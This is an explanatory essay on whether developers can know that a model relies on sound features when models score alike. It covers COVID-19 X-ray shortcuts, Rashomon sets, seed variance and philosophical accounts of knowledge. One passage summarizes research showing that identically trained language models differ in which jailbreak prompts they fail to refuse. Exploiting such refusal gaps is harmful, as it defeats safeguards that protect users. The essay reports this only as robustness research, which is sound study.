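# Whether developers can know a deployed model uses sound features when validation cannot tell models apart

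## Choosing among models that score alike

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples, and its developer usually judges it by how well it performs on other examples held out of training. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built thousands of models to detect the disease on chest X-rays and CT scans, and many of the X-ray models performed very well on held-out examples. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, at the University of Washington, suspected that something other than lung disease explained the results. In 2021 they published an audit, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

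Their suspicion came from how the data was assembled. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023), a philosophical paper that starts from this case, describes positives from a dataset on GitHub and negatives from the US National Institutes of Health. Any difference between the two collections, medically relevant or not, was therefore correlated with the diagnosis. Janizek called this worst-case confounding and told the university's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

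The team designed a model representative of dozens of published ones for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, then audited hundreds of slight variations of it, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models did well on held-out images from the original collections but much worse on images standing in for new hospitals, losing about half of their performance according to Oh and Jin (2026) in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Heat maps of the regions that influenced each answer sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the small text markers that label left and right. To check whether the markers mattered, the team swapped them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same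 size. Performance dropped by a similar amount when the team trained on a second dataset, which was presumably cleaner because it came from a single region.

(DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.)

The problem predates COVID-19. In 2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reported results as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system, without using the images, reached 0.861 on a pooled test set from two systems. A neural network trained on images from both systems reached 0.931 on its internal test and 0.815 at a third system. These figures show that knowing the hospital system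 was enough to score well on the pooled test, but they do not prove that the network used this information. X-rays can also reveal their source. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a classifier to identify which dataset an X-ray came from, and it was right nearly every time.

### How a developer ends up with one model

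A developer starts with labelled examples, such as X-rays marked as showing a disease or not, and sets some aside. In a fairly typical procedure, Rafferty and Rajan trained on 80% of their images and split the rest between validation and testing, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

A neural network is in effect a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, batch by batch, to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the labels. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights from one moment in a training run. Rafferty and Rajan allowed up to 50 passes through the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the validation images. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Theirs was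 34, a number with no medical significance. The *pipeline* is the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model: the data, the architecture, the training settings and the rule for selecting a checkpoint.

The *validation score* is the finished model's accuracy on held-out data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In the COVID-19 case, the held-out images came from the same two collections as the training images, with the same markers and framing, so recognizing which collection an image came from did not lower a network's score.

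Rerunning a pipeline with a new seed gives a different model. DeGrave told Physics World that "a whole range of models" could emerge from the published COVID-19 recipes. Such models may still have almost identical scores. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies scored 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. These scores give a developer hardly any reason to prefer one copy to another, though the copies can behave quite differently on other kinds of image.

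A small lead in score is weak evidence that one model is better, even when the models have different designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues that in 86% of medical imaging classification papers, the claim to beat a competitor had more than a 5% probability of being false. That estimate did not account for underspecification, and including the variation between seeds means such a claim needs stronger evidence.

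Researchers call the collection of near-equal models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several witnesses give coherent but incompatible accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it on the training loss. A developer who chooses by validation performance can put the validation loss in its place:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

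Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models being considered, $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$, $f^*$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of extra loss the developer will tolerate. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), $\varepsilon$ typically corresponds to a drop in accuracy of 1–3%. If the best model is right on 94% of held-out images and the developer tolerates a drop of one percentage point, every model with an accuracy of at least 93% is in the Rashomon set.

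Nobody can list the full Rashomon set for a neural network. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, describe the usual substitute, which is to retrain from different random starts and discard any model that falls outside the tolerance. They also call it arbitrary to choose one member on performance alone. That seems right, but developers can still choose on other grounds. *Interpretable Machine Learning* treats a large Rashomon set as an opportunity because the developer can search it for a model with another desirable property.

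D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline *underspecified* when it could return many models with equivalent held-out performance. This is a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere. They illustrate it with a simulated epidemic in which infections at first grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days and a rate of 0.4 with 10 days both give 0.3, so both fit the early data, but they forecast different epidemics.

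Some models fail in use because getting the best validation score requires relying on the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the image lacked, in which case a model that ignored it would have scored worse, and every retrained copy should show the same fault. In underspecification, by contrast, a good model would score just as well, but the pipeline has no way to favor it. The COVID-19 models are probably closer to the skin-lesion case, since the source of an image separated positives from negatives perfectly.

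### Generalizing and using sound features

A developer who deploys a model might be claiming that it will generalize, meaning that it will do about as well in use as it did in validation, or that it uses sound features. A *sound feature* is a property of the input whose link to the right answer holds across the conditions in which the model will be used. A *shortcut* is a property that predicts the answer in the training data but not in all of those conditions.

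Whether a feature is sound therefore depends on where the model will be used. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that separates COVID-19 patients from healthy ones but misclassifies SARS as COVID-19. Where SARS is very rare, the lung patterns the detector relies on work well enough. In a hospital with many SARS patients, relying on the same patterns leads to misdiagnoses, even though the patterns are medically relevant.

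The two claims are usually both true or both false, but one can be true without the other. Vandenburgh shows how with a toy model. The inputs $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and the task is to report $x$, so $y$ is irrelevant. The model computes $z = x + 0.3xy$ and answers 1 if $z$ is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
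| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The irrelevant input $y$ changes $z$ in the last row, and an explanation of that answer could reasonably list $y$ as a factor. Yet the answer is correct in every row, and no change in how often $y$ occurs could make it wrong. The model therefore generalizes even though an unsound feature influences its workings. Finding a trace of an irrelevant feature inside a model is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether the model will fail.

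A model can also do well for a long time on a shortcut. In another of Vandenburgh's examples, a model that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the picture might be very accurate in the wild but fail on a gull in a car park. Oh and Jin discuss a harder case from the COVID-19 audit, where some differences in how patients were positioned had the same relation to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. A model that relied on positioning could therefore pass a test at the other hospital without using signs of disease.

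Poor performance at a new hospital does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. A classifier gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the image counts as positive. Rafferty and Rajan set cut-offs on one dataset and applied them unchanged to others. One of their networks, trained on Spanish X-rays, still ranked patients fairly well when tested on American ones, with an AUC of 0.814 compared with 0.944 on Spanish X-rays. But at the original cut-offs, it correctly identified 99% of positives and only about 12% of negatives (averages over six categories). Part of that failure looks like a badly placed cut-off, which a developer could correct without changing what the network responds to.

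The patients mainly need the model to generalize. The developer cares about sound features mostly as evidence that it will. She cannot test the model on next year's patients, but if she knew that it relied on features that will hold up, she would have a reason to expect it to do well on those patients.

### Knowledge and luck

Before 1963 most philosophers of knowledge accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, or a true belief held on good grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* recounts how Edmund Gettier overturned this view with two short counterexamples. Bertrand Russell had published a simpler one in 1948. In the version on Cambridge Blog's *Knowing What Knowing Is* (2018), someone walks past a wall clock, sees that it shows 9:12 and believes that it is 9:12. It is 9:12, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. The belief is true, and reading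 a clock is normally a good way to form it, but the passer-by does not know the time. *Epistemic luck* is this kind of luck, where a belief is true by chance in a way that stops it from being knowledge.

Some luck is compatible with knowledge. In the encyclopedia's example, a bank robber's mask slips just as the teller looks up, and she recognizes the robber as the bank's president. She was lucky to get the evidence, but given what she saw, it is no accident that her belief is true, and she knows who robbed the bank.

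Luck can enter in two places with a machine-learning model, one of which is the individual answer. Vandenburgh imagines a COVID-19 detector that is accurate overall but relies partly on the space above a patient's shoulders. It correctly labels a patient positive. A doctor who accepts the label has a true belief, but holds it partly because of how the patient happened to be standing. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the same idea to models that act correctly but give an incorrect explanation, and counts their success as lucky.

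Luck can also affect the developer's belief about the model as a whole. Oh and Jin describe a scientist who correctly believes that her model shares the structure of the thing it predicts. She would have had the same evidence if her model had worked in a quite different way. They conclude that she doesn't know her belief is true, because it is true only by luck in which of the two models she got. Their scientist wants to learn about the world from her model, whereas a developer wants to know whether the model will keep working well, but the same worry applies.

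Luck in a classifier's diagnoses is independent of luck in its developer's beliefs about how it works. A classifier that relies on signs of lung disease may diagnose patients correctly without luck, even if its developer is only right by luck about what it relies on. A developer may also know that a classifier relies on the source of the image, though it still gets some patients right by accident.

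### Twenty classifiers

Suppose a developer runs one pipeline 20 times, changing only the seed, and gets 20 X-ray classifiers with indistinguishable validation scores. All 20 belong to the Rashomon set at any sensible tolerance. Fourteen rely on pathology, and the other six rely on image source, which correlates with disease in the training collections closely enough to produce the same score. The developer picks one of the 14, perhaps because its score is higher in the third decimal place, and deploys it at new hospitals where source and disease are no longer correlated. She does not know that the classifiers fall into two groups, let alone how many are in each. She believes, correctly, that her classifier will generalize and that it uses sound features.

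The example is simplified. Real networks can mix the two kinds of feature, as the COVID-19 heat maps suggest, and the figure of 14 out of 20 is assumed. In the data that DeGrave and his colleagues examined, the share of sound models may have been close to zero.

The bank teller would have had different evidence if someone else had been behind the mask. The developer's validation score would have been the same if she had picked one of the six unsound models, so in that respect she is closer to the person looking at the stopped clock. But most of the models she could have picked were sound, whereas a stopped clock shows the wrong time for almost the whole day. How much that helps her depends on what makes a belief lucky. Under the two main proposals, safety and sensitivity, a belief is lucky if it could easily have been false or if she would still hold it if it were false, respectively.

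## What a validation score shows and what it leaves open

A developer has a validation score for each of 20 X-ray classifiers and wants to know how much she can conclude from it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, start with the simplest case, in which she receives a finished model and tests it on random examples not used in its training. The share it gets right is then an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the distribution the examples came from, which means that the errors in the estimate would average out to zero over many such samples.

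How far off a single estimate might be depends mostly on the number of examples. Wassily Hoeffding proved a useful limit in 1963. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and its accuracy on $n$ independent held-out cases is $\hat a$, then for any margin $t$

$$P(|\hat a - a| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

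With 10,000 cases, $t$ is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A classifier that scores 94.0% therefore has a true accuracy between about 92.6% and 95.4%, unless the sample was an unlucky one. (Hoeffding's limit holds whatever the true accuracy is. Near 94%, the usual binomial interval is narrower, at about half a point either way.)

But the developer has 20 classifiers, and the more estimates she makes, the more likely it is that at least one is badly off. The probability that at least one is off by more than $t$ is at most 20 times the limit for a single model. The 2 inside the logarithm therefore becomes 40, and the margin rises to about 1.8 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because that number appears only inside the logarithm. If she had saved 50 checkpoints from each of the 20 runs, the margin for all 1,000 would be about 2.3 points.

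Since the 1.8-point margin holds for all 20 classifiers at once, it also holds for whichever one she picks, even the highest scorer. It no longer holds if she looks at the scores, adjusts the pipeline and tries again on the same images, because the new candidates depend on the images used to test them. Grote and colleagues explain that using the same data to pick a model and to estimate its accuracy tends to make the estimate too high. The usual remedy is to keep a separate test set and use it once.

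A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only data from the same distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe validation as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. For the X-ray classifiers, that means more images from the same two collections, in the same proportions. A million held-out images would shrink the margin to 0.14 points for those collections, but Hoeffding's inequality would still not limit how far accuracy at a new hospital could differ from the validation score.

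A validation score also measures only average performance. Two classifiers that are each right about 94% of patients can disagree about as many as 12% of them, if their errors fall on different patients. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) prove something similar for models that forecast a series of future values. Belonging to the Rashomon set, the group of models with near-best loss, limits a model's total error but does not determine where the errors fall. They trained 19 neural-network designs on 11 datasets and found that models with nearly equal loss often produced quite different forecasts, with some predicting changes in opposite directions.

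### Why equal scores are no evidence about features

Suppose the developer draws one of her 20 classifiers at random and sees that it scored 94%. Someone who knew that 14 of the 20 were sound could work out the probability that this one is, using Bayes' rule. Write $S$ for "the classifier uses sound features", $C$ for "it uses a shortcut" and $v$ for the validation result. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid v)}{P(C \mid v)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(v \mid S)}{P(v \mid C)}$$

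The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the result is if the model uses sound features than if it uses a shortcut. In the example, the two groups have indistinguishable scores, so a score of 94% is equally probable from either and the likelihood ratio is 1. Validation therefore leaves the odds that the model uses sound features unchanged at 14 to 6, a probability of 70%.

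More validation of the same kind would not help her learn which features the classifier uses. If she scored it on ten more sets of images from the two collections, she would multiply the odds by 1 ten more times, leaving them unchanged. She would become very sure that its accuracy on those collections is close to 94%, but she should expect that accuracy whichever features it uses.

Validation does rule out models that have not learned the task. Suppose there had been five more runs in which training failed, so that 14 of 25 classifiers, or 56%, were sound. Discarding those five for their poor scores would raise the probability that a classifier is sound to 70%. But the whole increase would come from removing classifiers that nobody would have deployed, and the proportion of sound classifiers among those that score well would stay the same.

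The likelihood ratio differs from 1 when one kind of model tends to score higher. The difference can be large, as *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) showed with breast MRI scans from a single hospital. The task was to tell image slices with a tumor from slices without one. The researchers arranged the training and validation data so that all the tumor slices came from scanners of one magnetic field strength and all the tumor-free slices from scanners of another. Two networks of different designs both reached 99% on the validation set, but on test images without this arrangement they scored 52% and 55%, little better than guessing. Trained on ordinary random samples of patients, the same designs scored between 71% and 79% in validation and did about as well on the test images.

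Someone who knew those last figures could treat a validation score of 99% as close to proof of a shortcut. A network relying on signs of a tumor would almost never score so high, so the likelihood ratio is close to zero. But developers seldom know in advance how well sound features can do, since finding out is often the reason for building the model. Weaker shortcuts are also harder to spot. When the team tied the diagnosis to the patients' ethnicity instead, the networks scored 85% and 81% in validation and 72% and 71% on the test images, and a validation score of 81% would not look suspicious.

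A much smaller advantage can matter if the developer always picks the top scorer. Suppose that scores within each group of X-ray classifiers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and that the average score of the six shortcut classifiers differs slightly from that of the 14 sound ones. The chance that the highest scorer of the 20 is sound then depends heavily on which group has the edge:

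| Average score of the shortcut classifiers | Chance that the top scorer is sound |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points above the sound ones | 25% |
| The same | 70% |
| 0.1 points below the sound ones | 95% |

A difference of 0.1 points is well within the 1.8-point margin, so the developer would still treat all 20 scores as equal. She also doesn't know which classifiers belong to which group, so she can't tell which row of the table applies to her. Picking the top scorer might be much better or much worse than picking at random.

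A shortcut that adds even a little predictive power will raise the validation score, as the ink around skin lesions may have done. But in experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, models with the right features did not have to give up accuracy on the standard test. Whether using the right features lowers accuracy probably varies from task to task.

### Picking the highest-scoring seed

When copies of a model differ only in their seed, the top scorer's lead is usually noise, so it is weak evidence that the top scorer is more accurate.

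Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, using a new random seed each time. The networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, and the best scored above 95%. To find out whether the high scorers were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

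The explanation is that a network's mistakes on different images are almost independent of each other. About 36.2% of the networks got one particular image right, and 60.7% got another right. If the two were independent, 21.97% of the networks should have got both right, and 21.83% did. A network's score is therefore rather like the outcome of tossing 10,000 biased coins, which varies from one round of tosses to the next even though the coins are the same. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that get image $i$ wrong, independent mistakes would make the variance of the scores

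$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For CIFAR-10, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

The same thing happened with a language model, BERT, which Google released in 2018 in two sizes, Base and Large. Developers adapt BERT to particular tasks by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing its training on examples of the task. Jordan fine-tuned each size 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. With BERT-Base, the 15% of seeds that did best on the validation set were just 0.09 points better than average on the test set. BERT-Large was an exception because its fine-tuning is unstable. Jordan estimated that the true accuracy of its copies had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21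 for BERT-Base. A developer who reruns an unstable pipeline and keeps the best result does get a more accurate model. Jordan also found real differences among image classifiers that had not finished training.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tried to identify a best model in medical imaging and mostly could not. They used five collections of images, including chest X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasounds, and four network designs. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They could statistically distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best. A high rank on the validation set was a poor predictor of rank on the test set. Even the network they had used to tune the training settings did not stand out.

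Part of this result comes from weak tests. The breast ultrasound collection had only 78 validation images, which gives a Hoeffding margin of about 15 points for a single model. The X-ray collection had 234, which gives a margin of about 9 points. Networks of quite different quality would look alike on so little data. The team also compared networks by their confidence intervals, and they acknowledge that this can miss small differences.

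They therefore also tried McNemar's test, which compares two networks using only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. It found many more differences. On abdominal CT scans, for one of the four designs, only 16% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best on the validation set. The best network was probably lucky on those images, so this result may exaggerate the real differences. "Equally valid" seems too strong for some of these networks, but a hospital with a few hundred labelled images would have trouble identifying them.

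The CT scan results also raise doubt about whether the guarantee applied at all. With the same design, the lowest error rate among the 50 networks was 0.4% on the validation set and 4.0% on the test set. This tenfold gap is hard to explain by chance. More likely, the official validation and test sets come from slightly different distributions, although researchers routinely treat them as coming from the same one.

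For fully trained models from a stable pipeline, a developer who keeps the top-scoring seed loses no accuracy and gains almost none. With respect to features, her choice among the 20 classifiers is effectively random, unless one group scored slightly higher.

### How far equal scorers differ

Models with equal scores can disagree about individuals, even on data like the training data. In the medical study, some patients' diagnoses would have depended on the random seed. The share of test images on which at least two of the 50 networks disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

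Larger differences appear on other kinds of data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from BERT's original weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples. On 9,815 standard examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. That range is well within Hoeffding's margin for 100 models at once, about 2.1 points either way.

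The team then gave the copies a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen so that models relying on different features give different answers. It checked whether the copies used the shortcut of answering "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a copy that relies on shared words will answer that it does. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

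Most of the copies scored nearer the bottom of that range, and the average was 19%. The seed affected only some of the copies' habits, and the training data evidently determined the others. When the first sentence was in the passive voice and the second wrongly reversed who did what to whom, no copy scored above 4%. On many pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, all 100 copies were almost perfect.

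D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in several fields. Their 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers had almost identical ImageNet scores, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated one. Jordan found something similar with 1,000 ImageNet classifiers of another design, whose true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary distribution and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

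In genetics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another, and the predictors differed in which variants they used. All of them did about equally well on British participants in a large health database. Their performance on non-British participants varied far more, and its correlation with performance on British participants was only 0.135. Because the predictors are linear, this variation cannot come from a peculiarity of neural networks.

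They also pretrained five versions of BERT on a large body of general text and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 copies correlated strongly with people's ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then measured how strongly each copy associated occupations with men or women, and compared this with the actual share of women in each occupation. These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some copies apparently relied on gender much more than others that were about as good at the task.

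The medical results in the same paper are more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and chance is unlikely to explain this. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more in accuracy on particular skin types than in overall accuracy, but some of those groups were small, and sampling noise could account for most of the extra variation. The differences looked systematic for only one skin type, and the team called that analysis exploratory.

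More recently, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared whole pretraining runs of language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, using different seeds. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, which made 150 models. For each one, they measured how often it failed to refuse each prompt in a fixed set, then correlated these failure rates between pairs of models.

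Among models with 1 billion parameters, two from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984, so repeating the safety training with a new seed hardly changed which prompts a model failed on. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed. In smaller models trained on one of the datasets, the correlation across pretraining seeds was 0.770 at 300 million parameters and 0.784 at 150 million.

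A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and models from different runs share most of their weak points. The team also did not select models with equal validation scores, so the 150 are not strictly a Rashomon set. The contrast between 0.984 and 0.811 matters more for a developer, because it shows that the variation she sees depends on which stage she repeats. If she makes her 20 copies by fine-tuning one pretrained model, they may be very similar, and she could conclude that her pipeline is well specified even though she has sampled only one pretraining run. McCoy and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone can also produce large differences, so repeating only the pretraining could miss variation too.

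### Larger models and the share of unsound ones

The best models today are much larger than any of these, and there is little evidence about how seeds affect large models, mostly because of cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which examines where the biases of language models come from, uses three seeds and notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Repeating the pretraining costs far more. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours on a data-center chip.

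Some of the best evidence above 1 billion parameters comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a released speech model with 2 billion parameters to 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, using six seeds. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. That would happen by chance one time in six, so it is only weak evidence that the top scorer might be a worse choice than a random one.

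Repeating the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family gave ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points. This time there were only three seeds, and three results usually span a narrower range than six, so the larger model isn't necessarily more stable. Roughly doubling the recordings and making them more varied seemed to reduce the seed's influence on most measures of how evenly the model served different groups of speakers, though some influence remained.

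Other evidence on scale is mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Late in training, copies of the larger models grew more alike, while copies of the smallest did not. If the trend continued, seeds might matter little for a model a thousand times larger. But the comparison used ordinary text of the kind the models had trained on, where the other studies also found copies to be similar. For rare words, the copies were less alike at the end of training than at the start.

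D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier, initially trained on about 300 million pictures. Its copies varied less than the ResNet-50s on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points instead of 2.4, but more on images with altered contrast, at 1.9 points instead of 0.8. Scale made the model far more accurate on both kinds of image, but it did not make the copies interchangeable.

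None of these spreads shows what share of models is unsound, even for the pipelines that produced them. The spread can be wide even if no model is sound. The 50 ResNet-50s varied a lot on pixelated images, but their accuracy averaged only 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so hardly any of them could have been good at it. The best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies still got a third of the swapped sentences wrong. How many of those copies count as sound depends on how much reliance on shared words is considered too much.

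A narrow spread of scores doesn't show whether the networks are sound either. Won and colleagues repeated their MRI experiment ten times with different patients, and every time the networks scored about 100% in validation and about 50% on the test images. None of the networks was sound, even though the results were almost perfectly consistent. In another pipeline, equally consistent results might come from networks that are all sound.

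Extrapolating from these studies to a frontier model adds further uncertainty. A frontier model has many more parameters than BERT, much more varied data, and additional stages of training. People also use it for a wide range of tasks, so a feature could be sound for one task and a shortcut for another. The share of unsound models could be much lower or much higher than 6 in 20. To estimate it, a developer would have to repeat the whole pipeline many times, including pretraining, and test every resulting model under the conditions in which people will use it. Developers can rarely afford this, so they usually have to decide whether to trust the one model they have.

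## Whether a true belief about the chosen model is lucky

The developer correctly believes that her classifier uses sound features, but she would have believed the same of any of the 20. Robert Nozick argues in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988) that someone knows a thing only if she would not have believed it had it been false. The developer therefore fails this condition, which philosophers call *sensitivity*.

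### Sensitivity

If the chosen classifier used a shortcut and the situation were otherwise as close as possible to the actual one, the developer would have picked one of the six that rely on image source. She would still believe that it uses sound features, because it has the same validation score. Her belief is therefore insensitive. Nozick also required that she would hold the belief if it were true. She meets that requirement, but only because she would have believed the same of whichever classifier she picked.

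Her belief would instead be sensitive if her classifier could go wrong only in ways that validation detects. For example, if the pipeline never learned shortcuts and only a failed training run could produce an unsound classifier, that classifier would have scored badly and she would have discarded it. If the pipeline sometimes failed and sometimes learned a shortcut, her belief would still be insensitive, because Nozick's account requires only that a shortcut *might* have been what went wrong.

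Ernest Sosa objected in 1999 that sensitivity rules out too much. In his example, a man drops a bag of trash down a chute and later believes that it is in the basement. He seems to know this. Yet if the bag had snagged, which almost never happens, he would still have believed that it was there. Jonathan Vogel made the same point with a golf example. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on epistemic luck, a fan can know before the Masters that the 72 players will not all make a hole-in-one on a hard 240-yard hole in the first round. If they were about to do so, against astronomical odds, she would still believe that they wouldn't.

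Both beliefs rest on induction, as does any belief that a model will keep working. A developer who has seen years of good results from many hospitals would expect good results tomorrow even if an unprecedented change were about to ruin them. This makes her belief insensitive, but it would be harsh to say that she knows nothing about tomorrow's results.

Some inductive beliefs pass the test. If an examiner rolls a die once and gives the whole class the resulting grade, a student who hears that her classmates got a B can infer that she did too. If her grade had been different, theirs would have been different too. The developer has no evidence that varies with her classifier's features in this way.

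Kelly Becker replies to Sosa and Vogel that the man with the trash knows only that the bag is very probably in the basement. Few philosophers want to give up that much everyday knowledge. The reply wouldn't help the developer either, because she doesn't know how many of her classifiers are sound and so can't say how probable it is that the one she chose is sound.

Sensitivity also fails to distinguish the developer from the man with the trash, since each would have held the same belief even if it had been false. But only he seems to have knowledge. An obvious difference is that bags hardly ever snag, whereas six of her 20 classifiers use a shortcut.

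### Safety

*Safety*, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false, captures this difference. Philosophers usually define it in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have been, and call a world close if it differs little from the actual one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three versions of the condition. Sosa's version requires that if a person were to believe a claim, it would be true. Timothy Williamson's requires that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Neither allows a false belief in any close world. Duncan Pritchard's version is more lenient, requiring a belief formed in the same way to be true in all very close worlds but only in most other nearby ones.

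Sosa's version is not equivalent to sensitivity, even though it is sensitivity's contrapositive, because a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. In David Lewis's example, Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone. It does not follow that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had, because he may have stayed home to avoid her. The man with the trash has a safe but insensitive belief. He could not easily have been wrong, because a world in which his bag snags is remote, but he would not have noticed if it had snagged.

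Whether the developer's belief is safe depends on how easily she could have ended up with one of the six shortcut classifiers. If she trained all 20 and took the top scorer, her belief seems unsafe. A slightly different sample of validation images could have put another classifier on top, and six of the other 19 would have given her a false belief.

Whether the developer's true belief is lucky is less clear if she trains only one classifier and always uses the same seed. With the same data, code and hardware, the seed fixes the result almost completely, so in one sense she could not easily have got a different classifier. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, calls this counterfactual closeness, which depends on what could in fact have happened in the specific circumstances. Dutant suggests that a theory of safety also needs a second notion.

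Close possible worlds can differ from the actual world in their pasts. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally sees red shoes on display under red lights. If the shop could easily have put out white shoes, she does not know that the shoes are red, even though the shop would have had to change the display before she arrived. Similarly, the hospital archive could easily have contained records from a few different patients, or the developer could have installed a newer version of her software. Either change would probably have altered the weights about as much as a new seed would.

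But suppose nothing of the kind could easily have happened. Her belief would then be safe, yet she would have no more evidence than before. Imagine a clock that has stopped at 9:12, and a man whose strict routine takes him past it at exactly 9:12 every morning. He could not easily be wrong about the time, but he doesn't learn it from the clock.

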